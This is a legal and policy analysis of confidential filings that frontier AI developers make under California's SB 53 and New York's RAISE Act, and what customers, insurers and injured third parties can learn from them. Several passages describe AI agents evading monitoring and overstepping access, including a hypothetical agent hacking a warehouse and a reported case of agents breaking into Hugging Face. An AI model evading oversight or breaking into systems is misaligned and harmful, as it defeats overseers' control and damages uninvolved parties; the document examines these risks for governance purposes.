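# Confidential regulatory filings on frontier AI models, and what customers and insurers can rely on

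## What frontier AI developers file with regulators, and who relies on it

Developers of the most capable AI models give governments risk summaries, incident reports, unredacted test results and, in some cases, the model itself before release. The public sees part of this material or none of it. The duties in US state laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

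In California, only some of the information that frontier AI developers report is public. A company considering buying access to a new model can read the developer's system card, which describes the model's tests, uses and limits. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a system card can also serve as the transparency report that the state requires at release, with summaries of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The developer also sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own staff using the model inside the company, such as the risk that the model gets around the controls meant to supervise it. It sends these summaries every three months, or on another schedule it sets, through the confidential portal described on the office's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial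 Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The buyer cannot read them, and within the office only staff with a specific need to know may do so.

### What a filing regime may reveal

The term "confidential" is imprecise here, because a regime may let outsiders learn any one of four things without the others: that a company has filed, that the filing covers a given model, what the filing contains, and whether anyone checked it.

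The public may not even know whether a developer has made a filing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can choose to let federal officials examine their most capable models for up to 30 days ahead of release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of these reviews or say who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman, its chief executive, said so. If a developer says nothing, its customers cannot tell whether it declined the review or took part without disclosing it.

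New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register by filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company and not its models, so a customer can't learn from it whether the model it rents is covered. Outsiders can't easily work this out themselves either. California's threshold counts the computing power used in the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes, and the developer holds that tally. The California Legislature seems to have recognized the difficulty, because it told the state's Department of Technology, which must advise every year on the definitions, to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

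An agency or developer may release a whole document, a redacted copy, or a summary that combines many companies' reports without naming them. A redacted copy can still be useful if the developer has to mark where it removed text and explain why.

Outsiders can easily mistake a filed document for one the government has checked and approved. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the state's bill set no particular standards for the public disclosures and simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but not their summaries of internal risk. The law firm Akerman, writing while a similar Illinois bill awaited the governor's signature, found no clear mechanism yet in either California or New York for verifying that a developer follows its own safety framework.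 Illinois adds one, an annual audit by an independent third party from 2028.

### The parties

Suppose a freight company buys dispatch software that includes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The software firm built the agent on a frontier model it rents from a developer, which makes the firm a "downstream provider" under EU law. The freight company is the business customer, and its insurer has to price the risk that the agent causes a loss. The agent then breaks into the computers of the injured stranger, a warehouse that has no dealings with any of these companies.

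The developer wrote the confidential filing and the regulator holds it. Everyone else relies on published documents and whatever they can get by asking. The software firm can bargain for information when it signs its contract with the developer. The freight company can question the software firm, which may not know the answers. An insurer can refuse cover unless its questions are answered. The warehouse had no reason to ask questions until it was harmed, but once it sues, it may get more information than the others because of how courts treat government records. None of these outsiders can collect California's penalty for a missing or false filing, because only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

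### Reliance, constructive notice and a register of loans

Reliance means acting on a statement in a way the law may protect if the statement is false. If the freight company buys partly because a system card says the developer tested the model for unauthorised break-ins, it has relied on the card, though a court would require more than that before awarding damages.

Constructive notice works in the opposite direction. It holds people responsible for knowledge they may never have had. IRMI's *constructive notice*, an insurance glossary entry, describes it as a "legal fiction" in which the law assumes that a reasonably diligent person knew of something even without actual notice. Here the term covers only knowledge that the law attributes to people because a public record was open to them.

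In the familiar case of a secured loan, a business borrows against its machinery and the lender files a short form, called a financing statement, with a state office. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Rule 111:1-3-37* requires Ohio's office to keep these records in an index that the public can search by the borrower's name. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1301.401* (2013) makes such a filing "constructive notice to the whole world" of the document's existence and contents. Anyone who later contests the transaction is treated as having discovered it on the day of filing.

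The effect matters when a borrower can't repay all its lenders. Suppose a printing company borrows $400,000 from Bank A against its presses, and Bank A files in March. In June the company borrows $250,000 from Bank B against the same presses, and Bank B files too. The company then fails with both loans unpaid, and the presses sell for $450,000. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1309.322* ordinarily ranks competing lenders by the date of filing or of perfection (the step that makes a lender's claim good against others). Bank A therefore gets its $400,000, and Bank B gets the remaining $50,000 and loses $200,000. Bank B's ranking is the same whether or not it searched the register, but a search would have let it ask for other collateral or decline to lend.

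CALI's *Part V Perfecting an Article 9 Security Interest*, a law-school text, explains that the form needs only the names of the borrower and lender and a description of the collateral. This gives third parties just enough information to make them inquire further, and they have to go through the borrower for the details. If the office indexes a form wrongly, a search may miss it, but the filing still counts. Under the official comment to the Ohio Revised Code's *§ 1309.517* (2006), searchers bear the risk of that error, so Bank B could search carefully, find nothing and still rank second.

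A confidential filing does not bind outsiders in this way, because they cannot look it up. If the developer had reported to the state in its spring-quarter summary that agents running on its model had twice evaded internal monitoring, and the freight company had bought its software in July, the developer could not fairly answer after the warehouse break-in that the freight company should have known. The law treats Bank B as having known because it could have looked, but even a diligent customer could not have seen the developer's summary.

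Suppose a developer files a confidential summary with a regulator, and the summary is reassuring but wrong. A freight company that never read the summary cannot have relied on what it said. The company can rely only on knowing that a law requires such summaries, and that a materially false statement about catastrophic risk exposes the developer to a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives the company some reason to think the developer took some care over the document, but no basis for concluding what the summary said or whether the developer filed one at all.

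Publishing an AI filing would not by itself make it a register entry. A system card sits on the developer's own website. Readers may rely on it, but nothing in the California act makes it notice to the world, so the act does not treat people who never opened it as though they had.

### What a public records exemption does

Public records laws let any citizen request an agency's documents, but the agency can refuse if an exemption applies. The First Amendment Coalition's *CPRA Primer* (2023) explains that the California Public Records Act contains specific exemptions and a general catch-all, and that other statutes contain several hundred more. California's 2025 AI law added to those in other statutes by exempting incident reports, summaries of internal risk and certain reports from employees.

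An exemption only governs what an agency must hand over to a member of the public who asks. It does not stop the developer from showing its own copy to a customer or publishing it. The California Legislature's *AB473*, which restated the records act, also provides that the act does not affect litigants' rights under the state's laws of discovery, the procedure by which each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents. *FOIA for Discovery Purposes* (Tomlinson, 1983) makes the same distinction for federal records, where a party to litigation may obtain relevant government documents if no privilege protects them and the procedural rules allow it. The warehouse may therefore end up better placed than the freight company's insurer. Once it has sued the developer, it can ask for the summary, and the records exemption alone would not justify a refusal. The developer may still have other grounds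 for refusing, such as a privilege, and a judge may restrict who reads the document.

Federal law also limits what agencies can withhold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, district courts may order an agency to produce improperly withheld records, and an agency may not use the act's exemptions to keep information from Congress, though another doctrine such as executive privilege might apply.

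A request for government records can be granted and still reveal almost nothing. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models and then sued. The government responded with 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly everything of substance was greyed out, though the pages did confirm the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

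### The arguments for and against confidentiality

The oldest reason for confidentiality is commercial. A full account of how a developer tests and guards its models would help its rivals, and according to the guide *FOIA Exemptions*, the federal exemption for business information is meant to protect both the government and the companies that submit it. The California Legislature cited security, finding that the exempted reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Reed Albergotti, writing for Semafor, made a similar case for keeping the federal review private. He argued that its real use is to give the government early warning of what new models can do, including in offensive and defensive hacking, and that a government would want to keep this to itself. He added that the science of testing is too young for anyone to certify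 a model as safe, so the public is missing less than it may think. Confidentiality may also encourage candour, since a developer that expects competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers to read its summary will write a guarded one, and the regulator will learn less. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody outside the office can compare a guarded summary with a frank one.

Critics answer that secrecy leaves claims unchecked and distributes information unequally. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the records case, told Marcus that review under terms that only a few powerful people know invites corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency". The complaint about unequal information comes partly from industry. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, officials briefed a handful of invited firms on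 the federal framework, and firms that weren't invited worried that they knew too little to decide whether to take part. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that by September 2026 more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework.

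Much of this dispute is about the government's rules for review. The commercial argument for keeping those secret is weak, because a list of criteria need not contain any company's secrets. The argument is stronger for a developer's own risk summary, but even there, trade secrets and security are mainly reasons to withhold the contents. They are weaker reasons against disclosing when a summary arrived or that someone independent read it, although the name of an unreleased model can be sensitive and news of an incident report could tip off an attacker. Lenders have long worked with a similar distinction. According to the law firm Dykema's *Expert QA on Priority Issues Relating to Existing UCC 1s*, a financing statement need not give the amount or character of the debt. Anyone who searches under the borrower's name can still find out that a lender has a claim and whom to ask about it.

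## California: public reports with redactions and confidential risk summaries

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they manage catastrophic risk in general, and a transparency report on each new model. They must also write a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, which goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois later copied this structure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, lists a published safety framework, often with redactions, among the measures that recur. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that a federal law codify the three states' approach.

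| Document | Who writes it | When | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Standing document, with a review at least once a year | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Staff with a specific need to know |

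The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If the freight company's software agent broke into the warehouse's computers and did $3 million of damage, the cyberattack would be far too small to count. Tests for catastrophic risk may still be informative, since a model that can attack a power grid can presumably attack a warehouse. But a developer could meet every duty in the act without writing anything about losses of the size that most customers and insurers deal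 with.

### The framework

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, the safeguards the developer applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run). The developer must also describe how it handles the risks of using its models internally.

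SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover and lets the developer decide what to write about them, but the developer must then comply with what it writes. Because the Attorney General can enforce these commitments, a developer's lawyers have a reason to promise little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to reassess the framework at least once every 12 months, and to hold back a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it. But on outside experts, it provides only that the company "may solicit and obtain input", so OpenAI could release a model without consulting any and still comply with that provision.

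Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) identified Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and said it would use this document to comply with the law, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI (2026) similarly published a compliance framework on 28 May and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A customer who wants to know which promises the state can enforce should start with the compliance document. Breaking a voluntary policy probably does not in itself violate the law, although making a false statement in one could.

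A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic gave this kind of visibility as a reason for supporting the law, arguing that developers could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. Customers can at least compare versions and see which commitments were removed.

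### The transparency report

When it releases a model, every frontier developer, large or not, has to publish its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The software firm in the freight example could find most of this on an ordinary product page.

Large developers' transparency reports must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. The entry on outside evaluators partly makes up for weak commitments like OpenAI's, because customers can check for each model whether anyone independent was involved. OpenAI's framework calls its equivalent of the transparency report a "Safety and Security Model Report" and says the company also publishes details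 in system cards, so it is somewhat unclear which document a Californian reader should look for. SB 53 allows either, as long as it is public and contains the required information.

The duty to publish a report begins when a developer makes a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Providing a model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count, nor does use by the developer's own staff. A company can therefore run a powerful model internally for months before it must publish a report on it. The developer also has considerable discretion over updates, because its own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. If the model behind the freight company's software changes and no report appears, the software firm can conclude only that the developer thought the change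 too small.

### The redaction rule

A developer may redact a framework or transparency report only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for redacting permits. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

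Suppose a framework names the two data centres that hold the developer's unreleased model weights. The developer could black out the names and add a note that it has withheld locations to protect its cybersecurity. The software firm would then know what kind of fact was missing and could ask for more under a confidentiality agreement.

SB 53 does not require developers to get redactions approved in advance or to send the full text to the state. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators. Under SB 53's five-year retention rule, the redacted text should at least still exist if the Attorney General sues or a court orders the developer to produce it.

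A developer can also leave information out without redacting anything. The redaction rule covers removed text, and much of what SB 53 requires is only a description of an approach or a summary of results. A developer that summarizes a 60-page test report in two paragraphs doesn't have to explain what it left out. OpenAI's framework has no marked redactions, but its security chapter mentions encryption, access controls, monitoring and staff screening only in general terms, and describes the list as non-exhaustive. The absence of redactions is therefore weak evidence of openness, since a document with several marked redactions may be more detailed than one with none.

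Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 104-page assessment dated February, contains marked redactions. One appendix near the end consists of a single line stating that it is redacted, with a footnote giving "public safety considerations" as the reason. Its title is also missing, so readers can't tell what it covered or how long it was. The next appendix lists security controls, and the entry on requiring a second employee to approve access to model weights has a similar footnote, but there readers can see what the missing text was about.

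Anthropic issued this report under its voluntary policy and handles SB 53 in separate documents, so the state's redaction rule may not apply to it. If the rule did apply, the missing title would be hard to assess. The developer could leave it out if naming the subject would itself help someone cause harm, but an outsider can't judge whether it would.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, partly addresses this problem. Its grounds for redaction are looser than California's, because the list is open-ended and includes personal privacy. But unlike SB 53, it requires external review of some redacted reports. If a report covers models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, and the redactions prevent a reader from meaningfully assessing its conclusions, at least one external reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy. The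 reviewer then comments publicly on whether the redactions were justified and whether they were material to any disagreement with the report. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether a report is redacted heavily enough to need this review, and the company describes the practice as an experiment.

### The internal-use risk summary

Under SB 53, the internal-use risk summary must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of frontier models, but the act has no list of required contents like those for the two public documents. A summary could therefore be two paragraphs or fifty pages long. A developer that sets its own schedule for sending summaries doesn't have to publish that schedule, so outsiders can't tell when a summary is late.

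The public framework helps somewhat because it must describe how the developer assesses internal risks, so readers can see the method but not the results. How much this helps depends on how the framework is written. OpenAI's framework applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is a model getting around oversight. It does not specify which cases, so customers cannot tell which internal models OpenAI's summaries should cover.

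Earlier drafts of the bill would have made more of this public. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opposition by replacing public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee issued its analysis on 11 September 2025, less than a week after the latest amendments, and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

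The same analysis contains a good argument against the change. The committee explained that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, while transparency reports cover only released models. It also repeated a comparison by the governor's expert working group to the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer. After the amendments, the state receives information about the period before release, which most worried the committee, but the public has no right to see it.

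### Whom the secrecy binds

The confidentiality rules in SB 53 apply to the government. They limit who in the Office of Emergency Services may read the summaries and let the office refuse public records requests for them. No clause prohibits a developer from publishing its own summary or showing it to a customer, an insurer or a journalist, and none ends the public records exemption if the developer does so.

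If the software firm asks for the latest summary while negotiating its contract, the developer's salesperson would be wrong to reply that California law makes the document secret. The developer may have other reasons to refuse, including trade secrets, security, export controls and promises to business partners. It could offer a redacted copy or let the firm read the document under a confidentiality agreement. The firm would still have to take the developer's word that the document matched the filing, because the office can refuse to release its copy.

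Anthropic's voluntary reports show that a developer can publish much about its internal use of AI. Anthropic disclosed in February that an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that its coding agent produced for more than 90% of employees. The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. After filtering, a researcher read summaries and roughly 20 full transcripts. The company also reported that most users approved code changes automatically, which weakened human review. A regulator would want details like these in an internal-use summary. Anthropic published them on its website, although a competitor or attacker might want them too.

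Anthropic's second report, in August, disclosed more than its first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it raised the company's rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal model the company had no plans to release, and that bioweapon filters had been off for the contractor chats. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the disclosure of so much that the company could have withheld, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, had made the related point that such reports still rely largely on what the developer says about itself.

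These reports also don't reveal what Anthropic told California. They use "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, which covers harms such as existential threats, while Anthropic's separate compliance documents use the statutory definition. Anthropic could therefore rate catastrophic risk "low" in the public report and assess it differently in the confidential summary without either assessment being false.

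### False statements and penalties

SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. As worded, the ban covers statements in confidential summaries and letters to customers as well as in published documents such as system cards.

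A statement is exempt from the ban if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the developer in the freight example writes in its spring summary that its monitoring detects nearly all attempts by agents to evade control. If its staff ran a sensible test and believed the result, the statement is lawful even if the test turns out to have missed something. If the staff who wrote the summary knew that agents had evaded the monitoring twice that quarter, they did not write it in good faith. A harder case is an executive who sincerely believed the claim but never asked the monitoring team, which might be good faith without being reasonable. Because of this exception, a customer cannot assume that a compliant statement is true. At most, it can assume that the developer either had reasonable grounds for the statement or was taking a legal risk.

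A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it makes a forbidden statement, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own framework. The original maximum was $10 million, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed both the cut and the good-faith exception among the late concessions. At the threshold for counting as large, $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a false claim repeated in four quarterly summaries might bring a larger penalty than a single one. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from making false statements about risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for them because its penalty clause names only large developers.

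Someone also has to discover the falsehood. ARI, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Falsehoods in internal-use summaries are even harder to discover, because journalists cannot check a document they have never seen against the facts. The act also does not make clear whether the Attorney General's staff would routinely see the summaries. The provision that expressly allows the office to pass incident reports and employee reports to other parts of government does not mention them.

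That leaves employees as the most likely source. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer has violated the act and report it to the Attorney General or a federal authority. This group could include someone who helped write a misleading summary. It does not include contractors, because legislators removed them in the same round of amendments.

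### What the Office of Emergency Services has built

The office, Cal OES, runs its confidential portal under the name of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The portal accepts internal-use summaries and incident reports, including incident reports from the public. The Cal OES page quotes the statutory schedule for summaries but offers no further guidance on what they should contain. It doesn't give the number of filings received or mention the annual report. Outsiders would find enforcement easier to notice than filing, because the Attorney General can collect a penalty only by bringing a civil action.

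From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act only requires the office to send these reports to the Legislature and the Governor, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them as public summaries. The Attorney General must produce a similar report each year on disclosures from employees.

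Neither report has to cover internal-use summaries. A reader of the first report will not learn how many developers sent summaries, how often they sent them, or whether anyone at the office read them. The reader may learn that the office reviewed, say, four incidents, but not whether any involved the model behind the freight company's software.

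## New York and China: public registers that withhold most of the filing

California has no public register of the developers that file with it, so an outsider cannot look up whether a company sends confidential summaries to Cal OES. New York copied most of California's duties and added a public list of companies. China publishes a list of services, with the name of each model. The authorities in New York and China withhold nearly everything else in the filings.

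New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate has published, replaced the whole original article. The rules on transparency reports and redactions, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, closely follow California's.

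The amendment also changed who counts as a large frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the old definition depended on computing power and the new one depends on revenue. Outsiders can check revenue more easily, at least for a listed company that publishes accounts. The computing threshold for a frontier model remains, and outsiders still can't check whether a model meets it.

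### The disclosure statement

New York's register is based on section 1428 of the state's General Business Law. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. It must also pay its share of the state's costs of administering the act.

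The statement identifies the developer, every name it does business under, its principal place of business, and each of its New York offices. It also names three contacts who answer questions from government. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more or did so in the previous five years. If the company is publicly traded, the statement must name only those who own 50% or more.

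Suppose a private developer has investors holding 30%, 12%, 6% and 4%, and its staff hold the rest in small lots. It must name the first three investors. If it lists its shares on a stock exchange and nobody holds half of them, its next statement will list no owners. A customer worried about a hostile investor with a 12% stake would learn more from the company's securities filings.

The section doesn't require the developer to report anything about its models, such as their names, the computing power used to train them or what they can do. The state prescribes the form and can demand more information than the section lists, so it could ask for the names of covered models.

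A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. If it fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, the state can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in the category. The prohibition on operating without a statement may worry developers more than the daily penalty. The Attorney General's penalties for other violations are up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

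The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It isn't clear whether the list will also include their offices and owners. The state could add them, because the section excludes only contact details from publication, but it has to publish only the names. A citizen could also request a full disclosure statement under New York's Freedom of Information Law. The act's own exemption covers incident reports and assessments of internal risk but does not mention disclosure statements, so the state would have to find a ground for refusal in the general records law, such as personal privacy.

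If the software firm in the freight example finds its developer on the list, it learns only that the developer has told New York it is a large frontier developer. The model the firm rents may not be a frontier model, since the developer may also have trained smaller ones. The list also doesn't show whether the developer has sent any risk summary or reported any incident, because those are separate filings.

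A developer's absence from the list is even harder to interpret. The developer may have no frontier model, do nothing in New York, or have failed to file. A company that trains frontier models but earns less than $500 million will not appear on the list, although it must still publish basic transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, as larger companies must.

### The portal and its registrants

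The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers have until 1 January to register.

Nobody outside the state government can yet say which companies have registered. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers both named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use the portal. The law very likely covers both, but these reports are not evidence that either had registered. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) pointed out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company, and that the portal is behind a login.

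The duty to publish the list takes effect with the rest of section 1428 on 1 January 2027, and the section sets no deadline for the first edition. Customers can therefore infer little from a short or missing list in the first weeks of that year.

A state spokesperson confirmed that New York may take enforcement action against companies that don't register but declined to give details, The Paypers reported. The agencies are also still hiring. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* identified Marc Gilman, whose appointment Hochul announced in September, as DIGIT's first full-time hire. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and was recruiting its staff, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

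### Who else may read New York's confidential filings

Large developers must send DIGIT the same kind of internal-use risk summary that California requires, and DIGIT must take reasonable precautions to limit access to authorised staff. The deadlines are somewhat firmer than in California, where the developer sets its own schedule. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department's current guidance is that summaries are due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. A developer can ask for a different schedule, but DIGIT has to agree to it. DIGIT will therefore know when a summary is late, but customers won't, because DIGIT doesn't have to publish the schedules it agrees to.

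New York differs from California more in how it handles a summary after receiving it. California's sharing clause covers incident reports and employee reports but not internal-use summaries. Section 1422 in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) allows DIGIT, at its discretion, to share both incident reports and summaries with "other governmental entities". DIGIT may weigh the severity of an incident, any continuing risk, the need to coordinate with other agencies, and the danger to trade secrets or security. It must also consider sending the documents to the Attorney General where appropriate.

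This could make false statements easier to catch. Suppose the developer claims in its system card that its monitoring reliably stops agents from evading control, but reports two evasions in its confidential summary for the same quarter. DIGIT could send the summary to the Attorney General, whose staff could compare it with the card and sue if the public claim was materially misleading.

New York has made it easier for officials to compare documents, but it has done less than California to encourage insiders to tell them when one is wrong. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, as Davis Polk noted, so an employee who knows that a summary is false would have to rely on the state's general employment law. California gives some of those employees specific protection.

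The sharing power does not let DIGIT give documents to the public or to companies that buy AI products. DIGIT does not have to announce that it has shared a document, and the freight company would learn that the Attorney General was reading its supplier's summary only if a lawsuit followed.

New York has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced models independently. According to The Paypers, it will work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, which are public documents. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* suggests that the centre may be able to study only what companies disclose publicly. If so, its findings could help customers judge a released model but would not show whether a confidential summary was accurate. Because the centre belongs to a state university, DIGIT might be able to treat it as a governmental entity and send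 it summaries, though section 1422 does not require this.

### A doubtful cross-reference

Subdivision 6 of section 1422, which keeps the summaries out of public records requests, appears to cite the wrong section. It exempts incident reports submitted under "this section" and reports of internal-use risk assessments "pursuant to" section 1421. But developers file their internal-use summaries under subdivision 2 of section 1422, and section 1421 does not require them to file anything with the state.

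The slip probably comes from California's act, where the duty to send summaries is in the transparency section and the records exemption correctly refers to that section. New York moved the duty to its reporting section but seems to have kept the cross-reference to the transparency section.

A journalist who wanted a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it. New York's courts read exemptions from the records law narrowly and make the agency prove that one applies. On this argument, the legislature exempted documents filed under section 1421, no such documents exist, and a court should not rewrite the clause to give it effect.

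DIGIT would have a good answer to the journalist, which is that "pursuant to" can refer to the assessments. Section 1421 requires each large developer's framework to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer carries out the assessments under that framework, and the summary reports them. Unlike the journalist's reading, this one gives the clause an effect. It also fits the rest of section 1422, which requires DIGIT to set up a way for developers to submit summaries "confidentially" and to restrict who may see them. It would be odd for the legislature to limit access among the state's own staff and then let any citizen have a copy on request.

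The article's wording is inconsistent elsewhere, which also makes an error more likely than a deliberate choice. For example, section 1428 imposes its duty on operators of a "frontier model", but its penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model". Section 1422 calls the same document a "summary" in one place and a "report" in another.

DIGIT would therefore probably win, but a developer can't be sure. Even if the specific exemption failed, the general records law would let DIGIT withhold trade secrets and information that could endanger someone's safety. DIGIT would have to justify withholding each passage on those grounds, and might end up releasing a redacted summary.

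Legislators do not appear to have corrected the reference. The New York State Senate dates the current wording of section 1422 to 3 April 2026, and in November Bot Mutiny cited the same subdivision for the exemption of incident reports without mentioning a change. The legislature could correct the reference with a few words before the first dispute reaches a court.

### What DIGIT could add by rule

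DIGIT could make more information public without new legislation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) authorises it to adopt regulations and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Its examples include information about what followed a critical safety incident, plans for sharing information, and sending the frameworks to DIGIT.

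A modest rule would require each developer to state on its website which of its models exceed the computing threshold and when it last sent a summary. The software firm could then check whether the model it uses was covered and whether the developer was up to date, without learning the summary's contents. The rule could apply only to models that customers can already buy, so that developers would not have to reveal unreleased ones.

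DIGIT's power to require disclosure has limits. A rule forcing developers to publish the summaries themselves would be hard to reconcile with a section that provides for confidential submission, and developers would probably challenge it.

From 2028 DIGIT must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Section 1422 only requires DIGIT to send the report to the governor and to legislative leaders and committees, although WRFA described it as public. The section also lets DIGIT include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could report how many developers sent summaries on time, which California's report does not have to cover.

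### Sharing reports between states

Other states might benefit from New York's power to share confidential safety reports. Keshav Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. He starts with the risks of internal use, since developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. As an example, he cited the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, most of which were running on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

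New York is a natural place to start because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator. DIGIT also seems to have adequate legal authority. Section 1422 allows sharing with "other governmental entities" and does not limit these to New York agencies, so DIGIT could plausibly send a summary to another state's attorney general under current law.

The main benefit would go to states that receive no filings themselves. CSIS lists frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, for example, but those states would receive no filings under the bills until they became law. A state could learn about a dangerous internal model before it had its own filing regime. States that do have one could check whether a developer had given each of them the same account. If a developer told New York that its agents had evaded monitoring twice and told California that they never had, neither state could discover the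 discrepancy from its own files.

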